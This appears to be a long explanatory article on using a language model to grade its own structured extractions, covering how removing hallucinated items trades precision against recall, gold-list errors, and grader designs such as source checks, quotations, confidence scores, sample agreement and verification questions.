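# Using a language model to check its own output: removing hallucinated items and the recall it costs

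## What is a self-checking grader, and what do precision and recall measure?

A large language model (LLM), a program trained to continue text, can turn a document into structured data, such as a list of entities, a table of measurements, or a set of findings. The result often includes entries that the document does not support. A self-checking grader is a second pass in which the model judges each entry and drops the doubtful ones. This removes errors but also some correct entries.

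Karim and Uzuner (2026), in *MasonNLP at MEDIQA-SYNUR 2026*, built a system of this kind for nursing notes. OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 reads the transcript of a conversation between a nurse and a patient and returns a list in JSON, a text format that other programs can parse. Each entry pairs one of 193 permitted clinical concepts with a value, such as a number for oxygen saturation. A second prompt then gives the model the transcript, the permitted concepts and its own list, and instructs it to remove unsupported entries, fix format errors and add anything clearly supported but missing. Over 199 synthetic test transcripts, the final output contained 2,844 entries, of which 2,236 matched the expert nurses' reference list and 608 did not. The output also missed 485 entries on the nurses' list.

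An *item* is an entry that a person could check on its own, which here means a concept together with its value. The *generator* is the pass that produces the items, and the *grader* is the pass that judges them. The grader may be a different model or the same model with a new prompt. A *hallucinated item* is one that the source does not support or, in a task without a source, one that is false. What counts as one item is partly a choice. Some nursing concepts allow several answers, and Karim and Uzuner's scoring script counts each chosen answer as a separate item. If a model lists four symptoms and the nurse mentioned three of them, the script counts three correct items and one error, whereas scoring the whole answer as a unit would count one error and no correct items.

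Correct formatting is not evidence that the source supports an answer. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs*, the company's models can follow a supplied format strictly enough that they never omit a required field or return an option outside the permitted set, except when they refuse or the answer is cut off. They can still return a permitted option that the nurse never mentioned.

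Legal citations show the same problem on a larger scale. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) used the model DeepSeek V3 to convert 328,605 Italian tax-court judgments into structured records, each with a list of the statutes and rulings behind the decision. The model can supply a plausible reference that appears nowhere in the judgment, so the system searches the judgment for each reference by its text, standard identifier, and number and year, and deletes any it cannot find. Ordinary code can do this because citations have a regular form. Piccioli and colleagues point out that checking free text would require another language model, which might also hallucinate.

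### Unsupported items and false items

A grader for document extraction should check each item against the document, because the task is to record what the document contains. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which a document lists 2001 as the year Google was founded and the model returns 1998. The grader should drop 1998 because it contradicts the document, even though it is the correct year. If the model had returned 2001, the grader should keep it, even though it is false.

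The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) adopts two terms from Maynez and colleagues. *Faithfulness* is agreement with the source, and *factuality* is agreement with world knowledge. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) turned this distinction into two formal tests in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. In these tests, R is the reference text and c is any single claim in an answer.

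- Faithfulness: the answer is hallucinated if R fails to support at least one c.
- Factual correctness: the answer is hallucinated if at least one c contradicts R, or is a specific claim (a name, a date, a number) that is untrue.

Both tests pass a correct answer with no added detail and fail an answer that is wrong or includes a false detail. Their results differ when a correct answer includes a true detail that is missing from R.

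That case is common. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers to general-knowledge questions for factual correctness, then asked seven LLMs to label the same answers. Of the 300 answers from Mistral-7B, a small model, the human annotator judged 147 correct. GPT-5.4 marked 144 of those 147 as hallucinated when its prompt was worded for faithfulness, and 40 when it was worded for factual correctness. Claude Opus 4.7 marked 28 and 24 respectively, so the effect depends on how a given model interprets a loosely worded criterion. The extra details seem to be the cause, or much of it, because when the researchers removed them, the share of correct answers wrongly flagged under the faithfulness prompt fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

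The references in that experiment were answers of a few words, which support very little, so the gap should be narrower when the reference is a full document. Valjakka and colleagues also accept faithfulness as the proper target for tasks such as summarisation. Extraction from a document is the same kind of task, so a "true item" here means one that the document supports, whether or not it is factually correct.

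Other tasks give the model no document. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) presents a benchmark of 9,045 questions that ask a model to list three to ten items from memory, such as the college teams that went undefeated between 2000 and 2024. A hallucinated item in these lists is one that is false.

Even when the source document is available, deciding whether an item is "supported" requires a test that someone can apply. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) describes a system that extracts triples (a subject, a relation and an object) and returns a supporting passage with each. A program compares the passage with the text of the paper and flags the triple as hallucinated if the similarity falls below a threshold. Excluding passages about tables and figures, the hallucination rate was 1.44% at a threshold of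 80% and 0.63% at 70%. These rates are probably too low, because string matching catches invented quotations but misses genuine ones attached to relations they do not support.

### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a document holds 100 true items. The generator returns 80 items, of which 60 are true and 20 are hallucinated. Three scores describe the result.

- Precision is the share of output items that are true: 60 / 80 = 0.75.
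- Recall is the share of all true items that appear in the output: 60 / 100 = 0.60.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall): 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 = 0.667.

The 20 hallucinated items lower precision, and the 40 true items that the generator never returned lower recall. By the same formulas, Karim and Uzuner's nursing system has a precision of 0.786, a recall of 0.822 and an F1 of 0.804.

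The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a system needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1. *AI-Assisted Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews in Education* (Schroeder, Jaldi and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Stewart-Evans and colleagues in which a model extracted research data with 90% precision and 25% recall. The ordinary average of those figures is 57.5%, but the F1 is 39%. In the 100-item document, a generator that returned one true item and nothing else would have perfect precision, a recall of 0.01 and an F1 of about 0.02.

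Precision is also much easier to measure than recall. An evaluator can check the 80 returned items one at a time without knowing what else the document contains, whereas recall requires a list of everything that should have been returned. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) observe in *Beyond Precision* that most methods for scoring the factual accuracy of long answers measure only precision. These methods split the answer into claims, look each one up and report the share that evidence supports. A model can leave out half the relevant facts without lowering this score. To measure recall, Jafari and colleagues first had to build a reference set of facts from retrieved documents. Measuring only precision is a serious problem when evaluating a grader, because deletions tend to improve precision and the damage they do appears only in recall.

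### The gold list

The *gold list* is the reference list of all true items. People usually compile it, and a scoring program then compares the model's output with it. Mistakes in either step can look like errors by the model.

Aliases can lower both measured precision and measured recall. If the gold list has "New England Patriots" and the model returns "NE Patriots", exact matching counts one false item in the output and one missing item from the list. Suppose the scoring program fails to match 6 of the generator's 60 true items because of their names. Measured precision drops from 0.75 to 54 / 80 = 0.675, and measured recall drops from 0.60 to 0.54.

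Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran deal with this in two steps. An algorithm pairs each returned entry with at most one gold entry, choosing the set of pairs with the greatest overlap in wording. An LLM then decides whether the two entries in each pair mean the same thing. Unpaired entries count as wrong. One-to-one pairing also prevents the same fact from being counted as correct twice when a model lists it under two names.

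Karim and Uzuner's scoring required exact matches, so differences in formatting counted as errors. Some concept identifiers have a leading zero in the gold list ("03") but not in the system's output ("3"). That mismatch alone accounts for 159 of the 608 apparent false items and 147 of the 485 apparent omissions. If all 147 omissions were correct items under a different identifier, true precision would be about 0.84 and true recall about 0.88, compared with the reported 0.786 and 0.822. The second pass made a much smaller difference, raising F1 from 80.27% to 80.36%. The gold list also contains 12 free-text pain descriptions, and none of the system's many attempts matched any of them word for word.

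Gold lists also leave things out. The nurses annotated "secondary diagnosis" 3 times, while the model returned it 61 times, often, it seems, for clinically relevant information that they had not recorded in that field. In *Kastor* (2025), a study of small models trained to extract relations, more than half of one model's apparent false positives could count as discoveries, meaning facts missing from the reference data.

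An incomplete list lowers measured precision, because true items that the annotators missed count as hallucinated. It can raise or lower measured recall. Suppose the annotators find only 80 of the document's 100 true items, including 50 of the 60 true items among the generator's 80. Measured precision is 50 / 80 = 0.625, well below the real 0.75, and measured recall is also 50 / 80 = 0.625, slightly above the real 0.60. If the annotators had found only 45 of the generator's true items among their 80, measured recall would have been 45 / 80, or about 0.56.

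Errors of this size in a gold list can reverse a verdict on whether self-checking works. Sun (2026), in *When Does Consistency Pay Off?*, scored identical outputs against two gold lists for the same 998 documents: DocRED, a standard benchmark for extracting relations, and Re-DocRED, a revision that adds 22,754 relations. One method, Self-Refine, has a model criticise and rewrite its own answer, and it deleted 6,942 items. Of these, 14% were true according to DocRED and 31% according to Re-DocRED, a difference of roughly 1,200 items. The rewriting raised F1 by 0.027 under DocRED but lowered it by 0.017 under Re-DocRED. The gaps in DocRED do not explain the whole reversal, because nearly half of the apparent gain came from tidier formatting and Re-DocRED also changes some entity labels. The reversal is clearest for the deletions alone, which raised F1 by 0.009 under DocRED and lowered it by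 0.051 under Re-DocRED.

A gold list can be accurate, but making one takes a lot of work. At least three people assessed every ListQA question, and an audit of 481 reference answers found errors in 8 (1.7%), mostly because of ambiguous wording in the question.

### The grader's two rates

Precision and recall describe a list, so describing the grader takes two more numbers. The *true-accept rate*, t, is the share of true items that the grader keeps. The *false-accept rate*, f, is the share of hallucinated items that it keeps. A perfect grader has t = 1 and f = 0. A grader that approves everything also has t = 1, but its f is 1, so judging a grader requires both rates.

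Published work rarely uses these names, and papers differ on what counts as a "positive". In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 LLMs judge feedback on students' faulty programs. They count a valid piece of feedback as a positive, so their true positive rate is t and their true negative rate is 1 − f. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the terms sensitivity and specificity for the same two quantities. Valjakka and colleagues count a detected hallucination as a positive, which reverses every label, so the true positive rate is 1 − f and the true negative rate is t.

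| What happens to the item | Rate | Label in Jain and colleagues | Label in Valjakka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, kept | t | true positive | true negative |
| True, dropped | 1 − t | false negative | false positive |
| Hallucinated, kept | f | false positive | false negative |
| Hallucinated, dropped | 1 − f | true negative | true positive |

A "low false positive rate" can mean that a grader lets few hallucinated items through, or that it removes few true ones. Extraction papers also use "false positive" to describe items in the finished list instead of the grader's decisions. Karim and Uzuner's 608 false positives, for example, are output items without a match in the gold list.

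A grader's approval rate is a poor guide to either t or f. If a share g of the items is true, the grader keeps g × t + (1 − g) × f of the list. In a study by Jain and colleagues, about 92.5% of the feedback was valid, and most of the models, all since superseded, had a t above 0.96 and an f above 0.75. At t = 0.96 and f = 0.75, a grader would approve 94.4% of the feedback, close to the correct 92.5%, while approving three quarters of the invalid feedback.

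A grader cannot recover items that the generator left out, whatever its two rates are. In the 100-item document, 40 true items are missing from the list before grading starts. A filter can only remove entries, so recall cannot rise above 0.60 and falls with every true item dropped. Recovering the missing 40 would require further generation. Karim and Uzuner's second pass raised recall from 82.03% to 82.18%, but its prompt allowed the model to add and correct items as well as delete them.

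## How does the second pass decide which items to keep?

Graders differ mainly in the evidence they receive. Some compare an item with the source document, some with a quotation from it, and some only with other output from the same model. Most published systems use one or more of five designs.

| Design | What the grader receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict against the source | The item and the source text | Keep or drop, often with a reason |
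| Supporting quotation | The item and a passage that the generator copied out | Whether the passage exists and implies the item |
| Confidence score | The item, or the probabilities of its tokens | A number or a level such as "low" |
| Agreement across samples | The item and several more outputs for the same task | The share of outputs that support the item |
| Fresh questions | A question about the item, without the draft | An answer to compare with the draft |

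In *ANCHOR-RE* (Ming, Han and colleagues, 2026), a language model labeled the relation between two named terms in sentences from biomedical papers. One sentence reads: "Olanzapine was associated with more discontinuation due to weight gain or metabolic effects." The model returned the triple (olanzapine, causes, weight gain). The gold list has no relation for that pair, presumably because the sentence reports why patients stopped taking the drug, not what the drug did to their weight. Olanzapine, an antipsychotic, is well known to cause weight gain, so the triple is true, but the sentence doesn't support it. A grader for document extraction should therefore drop it.

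### A verdict against the source

The simplest grader asks whether the source supports the item. NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking*, the documentation for a library that filters model output, includes a working prompt. It supplies some evidence and a hypothesis, tells the model to use only the evidence, and asks whether the evidence *entails* the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the evidence is. For the olanzapine relation, such a prompt would run roughly like this:

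> Evidence: [the sentence about olanzapine]. Hypothesis: olanzapine causes weight gain. Using only the evidence, answer yes or no: does the evidence entail the hypothesis?

The correct answer is no, but the prompt does little to help the model reach it. The sentence contains both terms and a causal phrase ("due to"), and the hypothesis matches claims about the drug in many other texts.

Which items the second pass keeps also depends on how it handles checks that end without a verdict. NVIDIA's library turns the model's answer into a score between 0 and 1 and blocks anything below 0.5. If the model uses all its tokens on reasoning before it reaches a verdict, the library records a 0. That is a cautious default for a chatbot, but a grader built the same way would drop true items just because the model ran out of tokens.

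Many graders use explicit criteria to reject items. *Self-Driving Datasets* (2026) describes a pipeline that mines biomedical papers and grades every extraction on five pass/fail criteria, including whether the supporting text is faithful to the paper, whether the extraction falls within the task, and whether its main label is correct. The pipeline drops an extraction that fails any of them, so each criterion is another chance to reject a true item. If a true item had a 97% chance of passing each criterion, and the criteria were independent, its chance of passing all five would be 0.97⁵, or about 86%.

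Ming and colleagues derived their grounds for rejection from the generator's past mistakes. They ran the generator on training sentences with known answers and, for each type of relation, collected the cases where it had reported a relation that was not there. Another model worked through these cases in batches of 15, alongside some correct predictions, and wrote general rules that would have caught the errors. The researchers kept whichever version of the rules gave the best F1 on held-out sentences. The finished grader receives the rules for the relation in question and drops the item if any of them applies:

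> Sentence: [the sentence about olanzapine]. Predicted relation: olanzapine causes weight gain. Rule for "causes": reject if the sentence describes an outcome involving both terms but states no direct effect of one on the other. Does any rule apply?

Here the rule does apply, and Ming and colleagues list the case among those their grader corrected.

The effect was smaller across the whole test set than in this example. Precision rose from 0.553 to 0.575, recall fell from 0.858 to 0.815, and F1 rose only from 0.672 to 0.674. These figures imply a true-accept rate of about 0.95 and a false-accept rate of about 0.87, so the grader accepted most of the hallucinated relations. The same method did better on a benchmark of drug interactions, where it raised the share of correctly labelled pairs from 84.1% to 88.1%. Part of the difference may be because rules learned from recurring mistakes can only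 catch mistakes that recur.

The second pass often rejects items that the source text negates or only speculates about. *RELATE* (2025), a system that maps relations in biomedical abstracts to a standard vocabulary, correctly flagged 77 negated relations in 2,400 abstracts. Of these, 32 used the phrase "not associated with", and 15 used "does not affect" or "does not cause". Explicit wording like this is probably easier to catch than an indirect denial, such as a report that an effect vanished once the researchers controlled for age.

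Speculation is harder to handle with a keep-or-drop verdict, because whether "may inhibit" counts as a finding depends on the purpose of the list. *An Evidence-Grounded Research Assistant for Functional Genomics and Drug Target Assessment* describes a grader with five labels: supported, partly supported, unsupported, acceptable speculation, and speculation that goes too far. A user who wants only established findings can drop both kinds of speculation, and one looking for hypotheses can keep the acceptable kind.

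Checking an item against the source is likely to miss errors of degree, where the item has the right subject and relation but the wrong number or strength. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) checked medical answers claim by claim, found that the failures clustered in thresholds, ranges and the strength of recommendations, and proposes a separate checker for them. A later audit also found 113 claims that two verifiers had both wrongly rejected, so a second opinion from another model would not have saved those claims.

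### A supporting quotation

A grader's task is easier if the generator must show where each item came from. *SAFEPASSAGE* (Barrow, Patel and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle to legal documents in a three-step system.

1. The generator returns each item with a *context*, a snippet that it copies from the document as evidence.
2. A string-matching program looks for the snippet in the document and rejects the item if it finds no good match.
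3. A scorer judges whether the matched passage supports the item.

Exact matching would reject too much in step 2, because language models do not copy perfectly. Even the best models in the study failed an exact match for 5–10% of snippets, and Llama 4 Scout miscopied something in 42% of its items. The models fixed spelling and scanning errors, changed capital letters, dropped or inserted words, and in one case translated between English and French. SafePassage therefore uses Smith–Waterman alignment, a method that biologists developed to find similar stretches in two molecular sequences. It lines up the snippet with the most similar stretch of the document, allowing for gaps, and calculates

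alignment score = M / L,

where L is the length of the aligned stretch in characters and M is the number of characters that match. In one of the paper's examples, the document has "date(s) of hearing january 17, 2012" and the model wrote "date of hearing January 17, 2012". Of 35 characters, 31 match, for a score of 0.886. The system keeps anything that scores at least 0.6.

A threshold of 0.6 is lenient. If a model misquoted "january 17, 2012" as "january 11, 2012", 15 of 16 characters would still match. Step 3 can catch this error because the scorer receives the document's wording, not the model's copy.

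The olanzapine relation shows why that matters. Suppose the generator supports it with the snippet "Olanzapine was associated with weight gain", which leaves out four words from the middle of the sentence. The snippet has 42 characters and the corresponding passage has 70. If the alignment spans the gap, the score is 42 / 70 = 0.60, and the snippet just passes. The scorer then receives the passage with the missing words restored:

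> Extracted relation: olanzapine causes weight gain. Context: [verbatim passage from the document]. Explain whether the context supports the relation, then answer SUPPORTS or INSUFFICIENT.

The correct verdict is INSUFFICIENT because of the restored words ("more discontinuation due to"). A scorer given only the model's snippet, which omits them, would judge a stronger statement than the paper made.

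Barrow and colleagues compared several scorers for step 3. One was an LLM, GPT-4.1, with a prompt like the one above. The others were much smaller models, mostly *encoders*, which output a score rather than text. Their best encoder started from DeBERTaV3, an existing model for judging entailment, which they trained further in two stages. They began with about 40,000 verdicts from the LLM scorer, then added 500 human judgments, which took about two hours to collect. In the results below, a "positive" is a hallucinated item, so recall is the share of hallucinated items that the scorer caught, or 1 − f.

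| Scorer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3 without further training | 0.319 | 0.210 | 0.253 |
| HHEM 2.1, a ready-made hallucination detector | 0.800 | 0.235 | 0.364 |
| DeBERTaV3 + LLM verdicts | 0.937 | 0.705 | 0.804 |
| DeBERTaV3 + human judgments | 0.950 | 0.724 | 0.822 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.878 | 0.782 | 0.827 |
| DeBERTaV3 + both | 0.928 | 0.857 | 0.891 |

The best encoder let through about 14% of hallucinated items, compared with 22% for GPT-4.1. About 7% of the items the encoder flagged were actually supported. Barrow and colleagues estimate that the LLM scorer costs about $0.002 per item, roughly 2,000 times as much as the encoder, which handles 250 items a second on a modest graphics processor.

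The advantage came from training on the task, since the same encoder was nearly useless beforehand. The training and test items were also of the same few types, such as dates, judges and hearing locations. An LLM scorer can handle a new type without new labels, and models released since GPT-4.1 would probably do better than it did. For a fixed extraction task with many documents, though, two hours of labelling seems worthwhile.

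The usual weakness of this design is that the quotation can leave out relevant evidence. SafePassage's extraction prompt calls for a minimal snippet, the item plus one or two neighbouring words. That may be enough for a date, but a short quotation about a relation can easily omit a qualifier such as "not" or "in mice".

Missing context can also cause a grader to drop true items. *Every Edge Needs a Quote* (2026) describes a system that reads web pages to find out which healthcare organisations use which software. A panel of language models judges each relation from a quotation and at most 6,000 characters of surrounding text. The panel rejected 1,212 incorrect relations and 1,106 correct ones. Of the correct ones, 391 had passed an earlier check that used the whole page. The deciding evidence was sometimes a heading such as "Trusted by" above a row of logos, too far from the quotation to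 be included in the surrounding text.

### A confidence score

A grader can return a number instead of a verdict, so the user can choose the cut-off. One way to get this number is to ask the model for it. *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026) tests a system that decides whether a paper belongs in a medical review. The model returns a decision, a confidence level (high, medium or low) and a reason. The system asks the model to reconsider if its confidence is medium or low, or if the reason contains a hedge such as "unclear", "borderline" or "hard to say". Low confidence leads to another check rather than automatic removal of the paper, so a wrong signal does less damage.

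A model's stated confidence is generated text and may not match the model's accuracy. A standard measure is *expected calibration error*, the average gap between the stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that level. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) found an error of 0.139 for the stated confidence of recent models on chemical facts. A score based on how many of an answer's claims passed a database check had a lower error, 0.093. Asking for the confidence within the answer instead of afterwards made the models more confident but no better calibrated.

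The other source is the generator's own arithmetic. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and an item made of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ has two simple uncertainty scores:

- mean = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)
- maximum = the largest single value of −ln pᵢ

Suppose a triple has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9. The mean of their negative log probabilities is 0.61 and the maximum is 1.61. For a triple whose tokens all have a probability of 0.55, the mean and maximum are both 0.60. The two triples have almost the same mean, but the first has a much higher maximum because one of its tokens is improbable. A third score, *entropy*, measures how widely the probability is spread over all the candidate tokens at each position.

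A relation can get a low probability even when the source clearly states it, because the model splits its probability between wordings such as "causes" and "induces". A grader that treats this as uncertainty about the fact drops a true item. The reverse error is probably worse, because a confident mistake gets a good score. The olanzapine relation could well be such a mistake, since "causes" is the usual word to connect that drug with weight gain.

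*FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) compared token scores with other methods on biographies written by GPT-3. It used the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises a detector's precision over all possible cut-offs. On this measure, a random detector scores roughly the share of hallucinated sentences in the data. Random scoring got 73.0, the best token score 82.6, and the best method based on repeated samples 93.6. On a second dataset with fewer hallucinations, the figures were 21.7, 28.2 and 48.5. The comparison is somewhat unfair to token scores, because the researchers did not have access to all the original generators and calculated the token probabilities with a different model.

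### Agreement across repeated samples

Users of many commercial models cannot see token probabilities. Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales proposed a method in *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) that needs neither these probabilities nor an outside database. It runs the same prompt several times with some randomness and checks whether the new responses agree with the original. The method relies on the fact that details a model has learned well tend to reappear across responses, while invented ones tend to vary.

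SelfCheckGPT scores whole sentences, and a sentence can contain several items. FactSelfCheck applies the same method to single facts in the form of triples. A model lists the entities and types of relation in the original response and extracts its triples. It then extracts triples from every new response using the same list of names, so that the program can compare them directly without having to work out that two names mean the same thing. The score for a fact f over a set S of new responses is

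H(f) = 1 − (number of responses in S that contain f) / |S|.

The score ranges from 0, when every response contains the fact, to 1, when none does. Two variants replace the exact match by asking a language model whether each new response, or the set of triples extracted from it, supports the fact.

Sawczyn and colleagues tested these variants on 5,488 facts from the GPT-3 biographies. GPT-4o labelled each fact by checking it against the subject's Wikipedia page. Asking about the text of each response scored 93.4 on the precision–recall measure, asking about its triples scored 92.3, and exact matching scored 88.0. SelfCheckGPT, with each fact given the average score of its sentences, reached 86.2, and random scoring reached 65.8. Exact matching was the worst of the three variants here but the best on the second dataset, which was scored by sentence, so the choice of variant depends on the material.

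For the olanzapine relation, the prompt is just the original extraction prompt, run again:

> Sentence: [the sentence about olanzapine]. Which relation, if any, does the sentence state between olanzapine and weight gain?

Suppose ten new runs return "causes" seven times, "associated with" twice and no relation once. Then H = 1 − 7/10 = 0.3, and a grader with a cut-off of 0.5 would keep the item. The item could still be wrong, because every run uses the same model and the same sentence, so a misreading that comes from the model's training is likely to recur. Agreement between runs measures the model's consistency and does not directly compare the item with a source document.

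How often models repeat the same falsehood depends on the task. When Polat and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt, disagreement between the samples caught 86% of the wrong formulas for rare compounds, because the models produced a different wrong answer almost every time. They had expected the models to invent a formula and repeat it. But those models were answering from memory. In extraction, every run reads the same text and can misread it in the same way, so errors may well be more consistent.

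Checking for agreement can also flag correct items. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 5's answers varied slightly from run to run for formation energy (the energy gained or lost when a compound forms from its elements), so the agreement check flagged 94% of its correct values for that property. A refinement called *semantic entropy* groups the samples by meaning before measuring how much they vary, so two near-identical numbers count as one answer. Across all the models, it raised precision on formation energy from 0.36 to 0.51 but caught slightly fewer errors.

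Long lists are also harder to check because a sample may leave out a true item without contradicting it. If each true item had the same 60% chance of appearing in any run of the generator with a recall of 0.60, it would be missing from four of every ten samples on average. It would then score H = 0.4, which is worse than the hallucinated olanzapine relation. Asking about each item directly, as in the olanzapine prompt above, avoids this problem but needs a separate call for every item and sample.

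Generating eight samples takes about eight times as much compute as generating one response, and grading adds more. NVIDIA's library generates only two extra samples by default and uses a model to check whether the original response agrees with them. This takes less compute but gives a much coarser signal.

### Fresh verification questions

A model with its own draft in context tends to repeat the draft's mistakes. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tried to prevent this with a four-step method that hides the draft during the check.

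1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It receives the draft and writes questions that would test the facts in it.
3. It answers those questions in a new prompt that leaves out the draft.
4. It receives the draft, the questions and the new answers, and writes a final version.

In one of the paper's examples, the task was to name politicians born in New York, and ChatGPT's draft included Hillary Clinton. The question "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" produced the answer Chicago, and the final list left her out.

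The researchers tested the method with Llama 65B, a model from early 2023, on 56 list questions of this kind. On average, hallucinated names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, and true names fell from 0.59 to 0.38, a loss of about a third. Precision rose from 0.17 to 0.36. When the model wrote and answered the verification questions in one prompt, with the draft still visible, precision reached only 0.29. The method worked because the model was better at single questions than at lists. It answered about 70% of the verification questions correctly, but only 17% of the names in its drafts were right.

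The wording of the questions also seems to matter. On a harder set of 55 list questions, open questions ("Where was she born?") gave a precision of 0.22, and yes/no questions ("Was she born in New York?") gave 0.19. The difference is small and so is the test, but the result fits the researchers' observation that ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever fact a yes/no question contained.

The last step of Chain-of-Verification rewrites the answer, so it can add items as well as remove them. On questions with several short answers, recall rose from 0.38 to 0.46. Rewriting can also damage the original answer. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites an editing system called EFEC that made answers better supported by evidence but preserved their original intent in only 16% of cases. A grader that can only keep or drop items avoids that risk.

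In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) trained models to do the whole check themselves. The model answers a question, answers a related verification question independently, then answers the original question again. It declines to reply if its two answers to the original question conflict. With one version of this training, Gemma-2-9B's wrong answers to trivia questions fell from 22.0% to 9.7% of the total, and its correct answers fell from 77.0% to 74.3%.

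*Apodex 1.1* (2026), which describes a team of cooperating AI agents, also keeps the verifier separate but doesn't ask it a fresh question. The verifier receives one claim and the supporting evidence, without the history of how the main agent reached the claim. The developers argue that a verifier with the full history inherits the main agent's assumptions, and that one asked to solve the whole problem again may introduce new errors. This method is close to a verdict against the source, with tighter control over what else the verifier receives.

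The original method's main weakness is that it cannot check facts the model never learned. When Polat and colleagues tried Chain-of-Verification on chemical data in 2026, without outside sources, it did not improve results for any type of fact. A simpler prompt to criticise and revise the answer made formation energies worse, correcting 35 values but making 55 correct ones wrong. This weakness matters less in document extraction, where the model can answer the verification questions from the text. But a question can still test the wrong thing. If the list is of politicians, for example, asking where a person was born would not reveal that she was never a politician.

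### When a plain rule can replace the model

Ordinary code can replace the grader when an item has a regular form and finding it in the source is enough to verify it. The legal citations that Piccioli and colleagues checked meet both conditions, as do most dates, identifiers and quoted numbers. The olanzapine relation does not meet both, because a program that looked up its two terms would find them in the sentence and approve the item.

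In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026) split the checking between code and a model in a system that writes damage reports on medical devices. Code compares dates, identifiers and numbers with the input after converting them to a common format, so that 2024-11-03 matches 03.11.2024. A model scores how similar in meaning free-text statements are to the source. The system caught over 83% of hallucinations in structured data and 72% of those in free text. Similarity is a weaker test than entailment because a sentence and its negation are usually about the same thing.

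Rules tend to remove few correct items, but they also catch only a small share of the incorrect ones. In *Every Edge Needs a Quote*, simple checks on the form of each item blocked 78 incorrect relations and 16 correct ones, a far better ratio than the panel of language models achieved. But those 78 were only about 5% of the incorrect relations in the data, so it makes sense to run the rules first and leave the remaining items to a model. Polat and colleagues ordered their checks by the resources each one needed. Of the claims their system could check, 41% needed only a test of the formula's syntax, and almost all the others needed only a lookup in a database or reference table.

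Recall depends on how a system combines the two kinds of check. In the functional genomics assistant, a statement loses its "supported" label if it fails either the rule or the model's check. If a rule kept 98% of true items and a model kept 90%, and their mistakes were independent, a system that required items to pass both would keep about 88%.

Rules also make mistakes, usually because a correct item takes an unexpected form. Polat and colleagues' program could not read chemical formulas with subscript characters. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote its formulas that way, so the program caught almost none of its errors. Reference data can also cause mistakes. The same program flagged 116 values for the band gap, which determines how a material conducts electricity, but 107 of them were correct. The models had given experimental measurements, while the database held theoretical calculations, which are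 consistently lower.

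## Can a model recognise its own unsupported items?

A model catches many of its own errors when the source text is in the prompt, and usually fewer when it judges from memory. In both settings it tends to approve some errors for the same reason it made them.

One argument for self-grading is that grading is a simpler task than generating. A generator has to find every item in a document, word each one and keep to a format, whereas a grader compares one item with one text. A second argument is that a fresh prompt leaves out the first answer, which would otherwise bias the model towards agreeing with it. The Chain-of-Verification results fit both arguments. Llama 65B did much better on single questions than on lists, and better still when the prompt left out its draft.

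The argument against self-checking is that the same network, with the same training, both generates and grades the items. It lacks the same facts in both passes, a sentence that misled it once can mislead it again, and it has already assigned the item under review a high probability. The best-known sceptical paper on the subject opens with the question of why a model that can spot an error made it in the first place.

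### Self-correction without outside help

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer for problems and answer again. Accuracy fell on almost every test. After two rounds, GPT-3.5's accuracy had dropped from 75.9% to 74.7% on school maths problems and from 75.8% to 41.8% on multiple-choice common-sense questions. GPT-4's dropped from 95.5% to 89.0% on the maths problems.

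Earlier papers had reported gains, but their systems used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5 rose to 84.3% on the same maths problems. The answer key stopped the model from changing correct answers, which it could not avoid doing on its own. Asking a model to look for problems seems to push it towards a different answer, and the wrong options in the common-sense test were plausible enough for it to choose them. Llama 2 scored 64.0% on that test with no review and between 24.0% and 37.5% after one round, depending on how the review prompt was worded.

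A filter cannot replace a true item with a false one, but it can still drop the true item. The main risk these experiments show for a filter is therefore a low true-accept rate.

Huang and colleagues also found that some reported gains came from a weak first prompt. In one constrained writing task, the feedback prompt contained instructions that the original prompt lacked. When the researchers moved those instructions into the original prompt, the first answers scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%. The same thing could easily happen in extraction. If only the grader's prompt defines a "finding", the grader will get credit for fixing errors that a better generator prompt would have prevented without lowering recall.

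Those were 2023 models revising their reasoning. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, came closer to filtering. They tested 37 models of up to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks, and each verifier simply marked a proposed solution correct or incorrect, with no reference text. Their measure, *verifier gain*, is the precision of the accepted answers minus the original share of correct ones. If g is the share of true items before grading,

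gain = g × t / (g × t + (1 − g) × f) − g.

From the earlier list of 60 true and 20 hallucinated items, a grader with t = 0.95 and f = 0.5 keeps 57 true and 10 hallucinated items, which raises precision from 0.75 to 0.85. With f = 0.9, it keeps 57 and 18, and precision rises only to 0.76. Both graders drop three true items, but the second removes only two hallucinated ones.

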